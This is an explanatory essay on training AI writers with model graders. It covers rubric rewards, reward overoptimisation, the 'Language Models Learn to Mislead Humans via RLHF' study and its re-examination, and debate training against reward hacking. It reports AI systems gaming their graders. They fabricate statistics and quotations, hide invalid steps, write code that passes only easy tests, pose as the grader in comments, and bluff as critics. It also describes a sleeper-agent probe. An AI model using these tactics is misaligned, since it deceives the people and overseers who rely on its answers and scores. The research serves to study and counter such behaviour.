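# Training AI to Write Philosophy for Model Graders: Better Arguments or More Convincing Ones

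## Writing for a model grader, and what sophistry means

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time, and its internal numbers, called weights, determine how probable each possible next fragment is. Developers first adjust the weights by training the model to predict an enormous body of existing writing. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A simple program can grade arithmetic by checking the result, or computer code by running tests, but no such program exists for an essay on free will. Developers can instead have a second language model grade the essay, then train the first model on those grades.

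That works for any subject a model can read about, and it costs far less than hiring philosophers. But the marks measure only the second model's approval, which an essay can win by arguing better or merely by being more convincing. Machine-learning papers call the model in training the policy and the marking model the judge. Plainer names are writer and grader, and a person can also be a grader.

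### How a score changes a model

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training run by a team at Scale AI, a data company. The writer was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It produced sixteen drafts for each question, which differed because it picked its words partly at random. The grader, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gave each draft a score between 0 and 1.

Next, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each draft's score with those of the other drafts for the same question. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Say four drafts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so the results are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. A positive value marks a draft above the group's average and a negative value one below it (*OR Else*,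 2026). GRPO then makes the wording of the first draft more probable and that of the last two less probable, and the writer produces a new batch. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 of these steps.

The update depends only on the drafts' scores, not on why a draft scored well or how good the group was overall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that GRPO values a draft only relative to others in its group. Even if all sixteen essays are bad, training moves the writer towards the highest-scoring one. The standard version also subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which slows this movement without changing which drafts score well.

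### How a rubric becomes a number

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the grader for a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used that as a baseline. Their own proposal was a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria made for each question. The grader decides for each criterion whether the draft meets it, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

*score = (total weight of the criteria the draft meets) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)*

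One of their chemistry questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the right answer is ethanol. The rubric has seven items, whose weights in the experiments add up to 5.3. Two "essential" items, weighted 1.0 each, are naming the right solvent and explaining the result by polarity. Three "important" items, weighted 0.7 each, cover solubility constants, emulsifiers and the chemical properties of the substances. The other two are a "pitfall" to avoid, weighted 0.9, and an "optional" item for extra detail, weighted 0.3.

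Suppose one draft names the right solvent but leaves out solubility constants and emulsifiers, and scores 3.9 out of 5.3, or 0.74. Another names the wrong solvent but persuades the grader that every other criterion is met, and scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. Training favours the second draft. The instructions for writing these rubrics describe an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response, but the scoring formula deducts only one point for omitting it.

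Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single mark, and this trained better writers overall. The weighted sum is still the usual formula. Shan and Shao (2026) use it as their basic definition of a rubric reward in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They class *Rubrics as Rewards* among the methods that make a new rubric for each question, whereas earlier work such as Constitutional AI applied one fixed set of principles to everything. The sum loses information because quite different patterns of met and unmet criteria can receive the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The grader can also misjudge individual criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026), a study of mostly medical tasks, uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the grader scores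 a criterion highly although the response lacks the information the criterion asks for.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, two stronger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers already in the medical and scientific datasets. Models trained on rubrics drafted without those answers wrote worse responses. The method does extend to questions without a single checkable result, but in its original form it still depended on reference answers that people had reason to trust.

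Philosophy has no answer key, or at least not one that settles a mark without anyone's opinion. Jim Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* tells students that a paper is a reasoned defence of some claim. They have to offer reasons, start from assumptions an opponent would share, and try to persuade readers who do not yet agree. Two students can defend opposite conclusions and both do it well, so a list of correct conclusions would not help with the marking even if one existed. The Harvard College Writing Center's *A Brief Guide to Writing the Philosophy Paper* notes that philosophers disagree about which questions are proper to the subject and how to answer them, so no such list exists. A marker can still check parts of an essay, such as whether Descartes held the view the student attributes to him or whether a step follows from the one before. But because the assignment is to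 persuade, a good marker is partly looking for persuasiveness. Pryor sees the risk in this and warns students not to throw in a "thus" or a "therefore" to make their reasoning sound better than it is.

### Sophistry

Sophistry is reasoning that sounds better than it is, and the word comes from the sophists, the travelling teachers of argument in ancient Greece. Clark and Bringsjord, in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024), define it as reasoning that is persuasive but logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Their fuller account also includes arguments that rest on a false premise, and it requires that the sophist know, or at least suspect, that the argument is defective.

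Well before chatbots, Clark had built a program to do this on purpose, which he called the lying machine. It used a psychological theory of how people reason to predict which invalid steps an audience would accept, and made arguments from them. One such step comes from a known puzzle about a hand of cards. Exactly one of two statements is true: "if there is a king, there is an ace" and "if there is no king, there is an ace". Nearly everybody concludes that there is an ace, but there isn't one. One of the statements must be false, and an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both statements have the same second part, so whichever one is false, there is no ace.

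Clark tested the machine's arguments on people in two experiments, published in 2010 and 2011. Some problems were ordinary, and others were tricky ones on which the theory predicted that people would go wrong. In the first experiment, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of problem was 22.2 percentage points for people who reasoned alone, 32.1 for people who read bad arguments written by hand, and 68.3 for people who read the machine's arguments. In the second, people saw two opposing arguments side by side, and on the tricky problems one was valid and the other was the machine's sophism. The gap was still 54.8 points, and people were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But the machine wrote the favoured argument on both kinds of problem and a person wrote the other one, so a preference for the machine's phrasing would also have produced a gap. The first experiment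 is therefore better evidence that the invalid steps themselves helped mislead people.

Clark and Bringsjord say that a language model can be an instrument of sophistry but not a sophist, because it predicts text and has no beliefs about what its audience believes. That claim is disputed, but the question about training does not depend on it. If a grader rewards an unsound argument because it persuades, the next version of the writer will produce more arguments like it, whether or not the writer has beliefs about its audience. It therefore makes sense to drop the condition about the speaker's beliefs and define sophistry as reasoning that persuades its audience but is unsound, meaning that it is invalid or rests on a false premise. Researchers use the name U-sophistry for sophistry that ordinary feedback training produces without any developer intending it.

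### Soundness plus everything else that pleases

A little arithmetic shows how training could produce it. Write the grader's score as a sum:

*score = soundness + appeal*

Soundness here is how good the reasoning is, and appeal is everything else that raises the grader's score, such as length, a confident tone, tidy formatting, vocabulary the grader favours, or undeserved credit on a criterion. Suppose the score is the sum of the two. If draft 1 has soundness 6 and appeal 1, and draft 2 has soundness 3 and appeal 5, draft 2 wins by 8 to 7, and the worse argument becomes the example for the next round of training.

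The grader in this example gives full credit for soundness and would rank the drafts correctly if they were equally appealing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a practical case in which the pass rate rose almost entirely because of appeal. One revision of a deployed system's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed a model grader from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had adopted the vocabulary the grader preferred. The system did not become more precise at finding defects.

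How much of a higher score comes from soundness depends on how much the two terms, soundness and appeal, vary between drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for the simplest case, where the second term is random noise unrelated to the first and both follow a bell curve. Soundness's share of each extra point is then its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If soundness typically varies by 1 point from draft to draft and appeal by 2, their variances are 1 and 4, and soundness's share is one fifth. A draft that scores five points above average is, on average, one point sounder and four points more appealing.

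Repetition makes this worse. Finding a better argument may require noticing a flaw that the writer currently hardly ever notices. In that case, none of the sixteen drafts contains the better argument, so training cannot reward it. But the writer can use a more confident tone in any draft. It therefore gains points by raising whichever term takes the smallest change, and once the drafts are about equally sound, appeal alone decides the ranking.

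Still, as Gao and colleagues point out, if appeal were only noise, soundness would keep rising, though more slowly than the scores suggest. Soundness falls only if gains in appeal come at its expense or the grader scores texts unlike any it learned from. Their example is answer length. Longer answers may well have been better among those a grader learned from, and the grader keeps rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. In an essay the trade-off could be more direct, since cutting a fair statement of the strongest objection makes the essay seem more confident but weakens its argument.

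### A reference score that rises, peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, went on to measure this. They needed a training score, which the writer learns to raise, and a more trusted reference score, which is not used to train the writer. Getting reference scores from people would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a language model that outputs a single number for how good a response is). They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons to serve as the graders. The team then pushed writers towards high scores from these graders, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means drawing *n* drafts and keeping the one that scores highest.

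The training score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the reference score followed *R = d(α − βd)*, where *d* measures how far the writer's output has moved from where it started, *α* the early gain and *β* the damage that builds up. The score peaks at *d = α/2β*. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the writer is worse than before optimisation. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in its formula. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to all the data afterwards.

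The decline began later with larger graders. Larger writers did not exploit the grader more than smaller ones, though the team compared only two sizes. Penalizing the writer for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping training early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the writer on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

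The fall is not inevitable. A grader that gives every draft two points too many does no harm, because it still ranks the drafts correctly. Wahi argues that a grader's mistakes matter only if they favour something the writer can produce. The writer can then exploit them to raise its training score while real quality stays flat or falls, which is usually called reward hacking.

The graders in Gao's experiment also differed from a model that reads an essay against a rubric, because they gave only a number. The writers were GPT-3-generation models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and they warn that the curves may break down once writers can. The reference score also came from a model, as it does in newer work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. So these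 curves measure the distance between one model's judgment and a smaller model's copy of it. Gao and colleagues note that the curves leave out the distance between a label and what the person giving it wanted. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look, to the people rating it, as if it were grasping a ball.

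## A 2024 study of misled readers, and the attempt to repeat it

Gao and colleagues used neither human judges nor an answer key in their experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained writers by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with independently recorded right answers, and paid people to judge the results. In RLHF, the grader first learns to imitate people's judgments. A writer that learned only to convince would win more approval without giving more right answers. The team reported that pattern, and the name U-sophistry comes from their paper.

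The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The conference's blog track later published a re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that the grader never saw the stories that the reading questions were about, and the writer saw only the beginning of each.

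### Two tasks and three graders

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one, so a blind guess is right half the time. The writer had to pick an option and argue for it in prose, which makes this the closer of the two tasks to a philosophy essay.

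The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. The writer produced a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

Both writers were small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for the programming task. The team first trained each model on worked examples of its task, then saved a copy for later comparison.

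For the reading task, the team tried two reward models as graders. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better answer. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them, so it wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, people judging a program typically wrote two or three simple tests and trusted the results. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle.

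The easy tests approximated human judgment well. Their results correlated with a human judge's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two human judges. The full set of tests, which determines whether a program is correct, correlated with human verdicts at 0.49. People's approval of a program therefore followed the easy tests more closely than it followed correctness.

### What the judges saw

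Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They also hired twenty people to judge the programs and kept ten, all students of computer science or electronic engineering. The training round removed readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, and programmers who were careless or whose verdicts looked like ChatGPT's.

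Readers saw the passage, the question, the two options and the writer's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Everyone rated their confidence that the writer was right from 0 to 100%, in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Nobody knew whether a text came from the starting model or the trained one, and nobody judged the same question twice.

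The team sampled 250 questions for each comparison. It reported the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only for questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. This restriction is sensible, since the trained model might otherwise look more convincing merely because its mistakes fell on harder questions. Each rate therefore probably rests on about 100 questions, because the sample included 100 that both models got right and 100 that both got wrong.

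| Task and grader in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false acceptance as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, the differences between the before and after figures in the first and last rows. In relative terms, readers accepted wrong answers about 59% more often after the model was trained, and programmers accepted wrong programs about 62% more often.

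Correctness, by contrast, barely changed. On the reading task with the Chatbot Arena grader, Chandna and colleagues put the original accuracy at about 52% before training and about 50% after. They measured the starting programming model's accuracy at 35%, close to the original figure. With the first reading grader, the judges were wrong more than half the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

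The error rate rose for 71% of the judges in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few especially gullible judges did not produce the overall increase. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten judges and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. People did not try less hard when judging the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes with either model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

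Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the writer's reward came from the answer key instead of an imitation of human judgment. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than before. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the argument, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and judges often chose "unsure". The larger rise in false acceptance therefore came with a reward for texts that look right, not with reinforcement learning in general.

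### How wrong answers got past people

The paper's examples are more useful than its averages for thinking about essays. One reading question concerned redirecting money towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer was that this could improve publications overall, but both models chose the other option, that publishers' funds would increase. The starting model defended this choice with vague reasoning about subscriptions and fees. The trained model opened with long quotations full of figures, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were genuine, it would concern national economies, not publishers' income. The judge, who could have checked the article on the same screen, agreed with the answer and cited the "statistics in the article".

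The starting model also invented evidence, but its inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, and judges noticed. The trained model invented evidence that supported the answer it was defending. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which is harder to catch because a judge who checks the quotation will find it in the passage.

The trained model was also better at sticking to one side. In one case the starting model argued at length for option A and then drifted into supporting B, and the judge noticed the contradiction. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent, though some had a bad step hidden in a chain of plausible ones. When asked how hybrid journals differ from fully open ones, it linked each claim to the next with "since", and the judge found the logic reasonable even though the last step did not follow. Pryor's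 warning to students about throwing in a "therefore" fits this argument fairly well. The starting model gave the same wrong answer, but said that hybrid journals mix two kinds of open access, and the judge pointed out that a mix of both could not be the difference between them.

On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to inspect because they had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled control flow. In one puzzle, the starting model put its key step in a function called "check", where a judge could see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper functions, so the judge resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. The judge believed the trained model's program and not the starting model's, although it passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's real tests, compared with 58.3% for the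 starting model's.

This could be a direct result of rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. Judges also wrote simple tests, and a model that learned to pass one kind would tend to pass the other, though the judges' tests never appeared in training. The trained model also made fewer of the crude errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Why a lie detector found nothing

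Even if a model's writing can fool a reader, it might still be possible to look inside the model. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and estimates whether some property is present. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had built one to detect deliberate sabotage by a "sleeper agent", a model its developers had trained to write flawed code whenever a particular cue appeared. They made the probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. The probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

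Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model, replacing the simple difference with a small neural network. They searched over settings and layers, and their best result was not much better than guessing. They concluded that sophistry developers build in on purpose may be a poor stand-in for the kind ordinary training produces, and that a detector that works on one may not work on the other.

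The paper does not establish why the probe failed, but a plausible reason is that RLHF, unlike the sleeper agent's training, does not require the writer to have two modes. The sleeper agent had one mode for ordinary code and another for sabotage, and a probe needs some such difference to detect. RLHF makes high-scoring wording more probable whether the answer behind it is right or wrong, so the activations behind a wrong answer may look much like those behind a right one. If so, a better probe of the same kind would not help much.

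*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references in models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, calls the 2024 paper its closest prior result. It also committed in advance to interpreting a null result in one of its own experiments in light of the failed probe. That is reasonable, but it means a single negative result on two small models now affects how other work is interpreted.

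### A grader that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues, who worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI graders. They began by rerunning the original code on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena grader. They reproduced the main result, with the training score rising while accuracy fell slightly.

But the trained writer gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team released already chose B for 88.5% of its answers. On questions with two options, a writer that always answers B will be right about half the time without reading anything, and accuracy had been near that level all along.

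A likely explanation is that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but not this much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle about 86 to 88% of the questions. As a check, they also had GPT-4o answer the questions using the full passages. It got 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions right, so it was a competent judge.

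Even a perfect grader could not have taught the writer to answer most questions correctly. The grader also had less information than the writer, because the code showed it the question, the two options and the writer's argument, but none of the passage. It could not tell a real quotation from an invented one, or a fair summary from a false one. It could therefore reward little except how appealing the argument was, which can happen with any grader when there is no answer key.

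Chandna and colleagues say the paper mentions none of this, which is nearly right. An appendix table of training data lists the first reading grader's inputs as question, options, answer and argument, with no passage. But the table also omits the passage from the writer's inputs, and the writer did receive a shortened one, so a careful reader could not have worked out the real set-up from the table.

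### What changed when the writer could read

In the re-examination, the team then made three changes to fix the experiment. They gave both the writer and the grader the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the writer reasoned before answering, whereas the original prompts had asked for the answer first.

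The writer's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during feedback training, and the training score rose with it. (The training curve in the appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%.) In the original study, which used the same task and the same type of grader, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

Since three things had changed at once, the team ran another experiment to separate their effects. It kept the new model and prompts but restored the old truncation, so the writer again saw a fragment of the story and the grader saw none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as the training score rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

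This result suggests that the original finding depended on details such as the choice of model or the wording of a prompt, which weakens it as a claim about standard training. It also contradicts the statement in the critique's summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing story and the shortened one. When the team restored both faults, there was no reward hacking, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. The team did not have the computing budget to find out which. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

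The prompts deserve more scrutiny than they have received. The instructions in the critique's appendix describe a system that checks every quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they tell the grader not to trust the unverified ones. Inventing quotations was one of the trained writer's main tactics in the original study. If the check was active during the truncated run, it would have blocked that tactic even though the grader could not see the story.

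If the training score rises while accuracy stays flat, that is still reward hacking under the usual definition. The 2024 paper also claimed to have found rising approval with flat accuracy. A truncated run in which accuracy stays near chance does not show that the writer's arguments were honest, or that people would have noticed if they weren't.

### The defence, and how far it reaches

The original team replied in the forum version of the critique (December 2025). The team says that the grader's flaws were deliberate, because it wanted to study what flawed supervision does to a writer. Nobody prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. The effect on the human judges, who were different from the grader and had the passage in front of them, was unintended. On this view, using a grader with exploitable weaknesses does not make an experiment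 a deliberate attempt to produce misbehaviour, since nearly every grader has such weaknesses.

The team says it left out the story to imitate real supervision, because people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer. This has some merit, since a passage of nearly 4,000 words takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read and the judges had three minutes. But a hurried person can still look up one suspicious quotation, which the grader could not do. The team also points to Khan and colleagues' earlier study of debate between models, in which the judges did not see the whole story either, but those judges had other help, including an opponent arguing the other side and a tool that verified quotations.

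The argument from hurried supervisors also does not explain why the writer should be unable to read the full story. The reply is only that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may accept it. Even if so, that applies to training runs with limited computing power, and the paper had presented its set-up as a standard pipeline made of "innocuous practices". Chandna and colleagues think that anyone running such a pipeline commercially would treat both faults as serious bugs, and they seem right about the shortened stories.

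The criticism has weakened the programming result less than the rest of the study. The study's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the writer towards dense code that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part of the study, and in the forum version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming grader also imitated human testers fairly well, so the criticism that it lacked essential information applies less. Still, the evidence is weak, with only ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

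On the reading task, Wen and colleagues have shown something narrower than their title claims. They trained a writer that usually could not know the answer, using scores from a grader that could not check it. The writer's mistakes became more convincing to paid human judges, who could see the evidence and earned more for being right. The critics who re-examined the study do not dispute those human judgments. They show that the set-up was far from ordinary, and that training made the writer more accurate in the one setting they repaired. They do not deny the wider risk, and they accept that training on the approval of a product's users has already produced misleading systems.

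The repaired writer was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody knows whether those mistakes fool people more often than the starting model's did. The 2024 paper's central number was the share of wrong answers that people accept, which can rise even as a writer becomes more accurate if its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and did not retrain the first reading grader, which had learned from verdicts on QuALITY arguments. Measuring how often the repaired writer's mistakes fool people would require running the repaired pipeline and giving the same three-minute test to a new group of paid readers.

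## Mathematics under a weaker grader, with and without a critic

Chandna and colleagues fixed the reading experiment by showing the grader everything the writer saw. A grader with all the information can still be worse at the task than the writer, and this will be common if developers use an older model to train a newer one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this case at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts determine the reward.) They rewarded the writer for the grader's approval and used an answer key only to measure the effect of training. They then repeated the experiment with a critic, a model rewarded for persuading the grader that the writer's solution was wrong.

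### The score rises and the answers get worse

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The writer was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed, and it could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The writer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

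For each problem, the writer reasoned privately, then wrote a visible solution ending in a final answer. The grader read the problem and the visible solution, then voted eight times independently on whether the final answer was right. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

It would be misleading to measure the grader by how often it is right. If the writer gets 70% of problems right, a grader that approves everything is right 70% of the time. The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the answer key and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to it. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the grader accepts, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the wrong answers it rejects. Then:

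*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]*

In a made-up batch of 100 solutions, 70 are right. A grader that accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If later in training it accepts 69 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 69% to 93%, although the writer is no better at mathematics, and its MCC falls to 0.33. The MCC also falls if the grader becomes too harsh and rejects right answers, which matters once there is a critic.

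In the runs without a critic, the writer's reward kept rising while the grader's MCC fell steadily. The writer's accuracy on the held-back problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Gao and colleagues had reported curves of the same shape, but their reference score came from another model, whereas the accuracy here was measured against an answer key.

The writer's tricks were cruder than the ones that fooled Wen's readers. It inserted comments in which it posed as the grader or as an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The grader's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The published prompt may have encouraged some of this, because it included an instruction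 to convince a judge who might be less capable than the writer and a warning that an opponent would look for errors.

Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the answer key set the reward, the writer earned much more reward on the training problems than on the held-out ones. The gap was much smaller when the model grader set the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a grader's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a writer could learn a trick on a few problems and use it on the rest. Training on only a fifth of the problems made the hacking start sooner.

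Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the grader saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, on the theory that errors would be easier to spot beside a correct solution. The writer hacked this version faster than the original, because the grader based its choice on things other than correctness. This is a bad sign for essay grading, where comparing two drafts is an obvious thing to try. In the other, the writer had to use short numbered steps that were easier to check. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because it spent effort on the formatting rules instead of the mathematics.

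### A critic with the opposite reward

Debate as a training method goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the DeepMind version, each round has four steps:

1. The writer reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The grader reads all of this except the private reasoning, then votes eight times on whether the writer's final answer is right.
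4. The writer receives the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes favour the writer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Their scores always add up to one, so raising one lowers the other.

Suppose a wrong but convincing solution would win seven of eight votes without a critic. The writer would get a reward of 0.875, and training would make such solutions more common. If a critic points out the bad step and the solution then wins only two votes, the reward falls to 0.25. A correct solution has no bad step to point out, so it should lose fewer votes. The critic therefore reduces the reward for solutions that persuade the grader by hiding a mistake.

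The same model played both writer and critic under different prompts, and training in either role updated the same weights. For each problem, the training software picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it, continued the exchange from each version to a verdict and compared the results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that developers would keep only the writer's first answer once the model was in use. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the writer's answers improve.

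With the critic, the grader's MCC held up for much longer, and the writer's accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near its peak instead of falling. A writer trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points (about 45%) between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues emphasize the plateau more than the two-point gain, which is right for philosophy, because a developer training a model to write essays has no accuracy curve to watch and so cannot stop at the peak.

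The evidence for the two points is decent but weaker than it looks. The team gives a 99.87% probability that the critic runs had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on the answer key.

Slower learning may explain part of the plateau. To keep the two-player game stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the writer's solutions. A writer that learns more slowly will probably also hack more slowly. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how much of the delay came from the lower rate. There is some evidence that the critic mattered too. When the team matched writers and critics from different stages of training, the writer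 seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run, but accuracy held up for the rest of training.

### What the critic learned to say

The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Conceding usually earns the critic little reward, since the grader then gives most of its votes to the writer. The team also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts.

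Some of what the critic learned was useful, such as pointing out steps the writer had skipped and claims the writer had not justified. The grader found these objections convincing. The critic also quibbled about wording, for example over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

In another test, the prompt told the writer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training then brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a habit acquired in earlier training.

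In a further experiment, the team froze the writer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do it reasonably well. When rewarded for getting the grader to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the grader. The team suggests that the grader's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the grader was too resistant to changing them.

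### A weaker grader and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the grader by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems and had to rely on what the writer and critic wrote. A writer without a critic hacked this grader very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the writer answer the critic helped more. With both a critic and a rebuttal, the writer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary grader with a critic and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, rebuttals had not helped the ordinary grader, probably because a single critique was enough to keep its judgment steady.

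The arguments were often bad. With the weak grader, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying errors. The writer also used capitals in its rebuttal and made accusations against the critic. Yet both the grader's verdicts and the writer's first answers improved when there was a rebuttal.

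None of this does much harm if only the first answer matters, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to train a model to write philosophy. Mathematicians can submit a solution without a critique, but raising and answering objections is a large part of writing a philosophy paper. One model learned both roles, so the weights that produced better solutions also produced the made-up quotations.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

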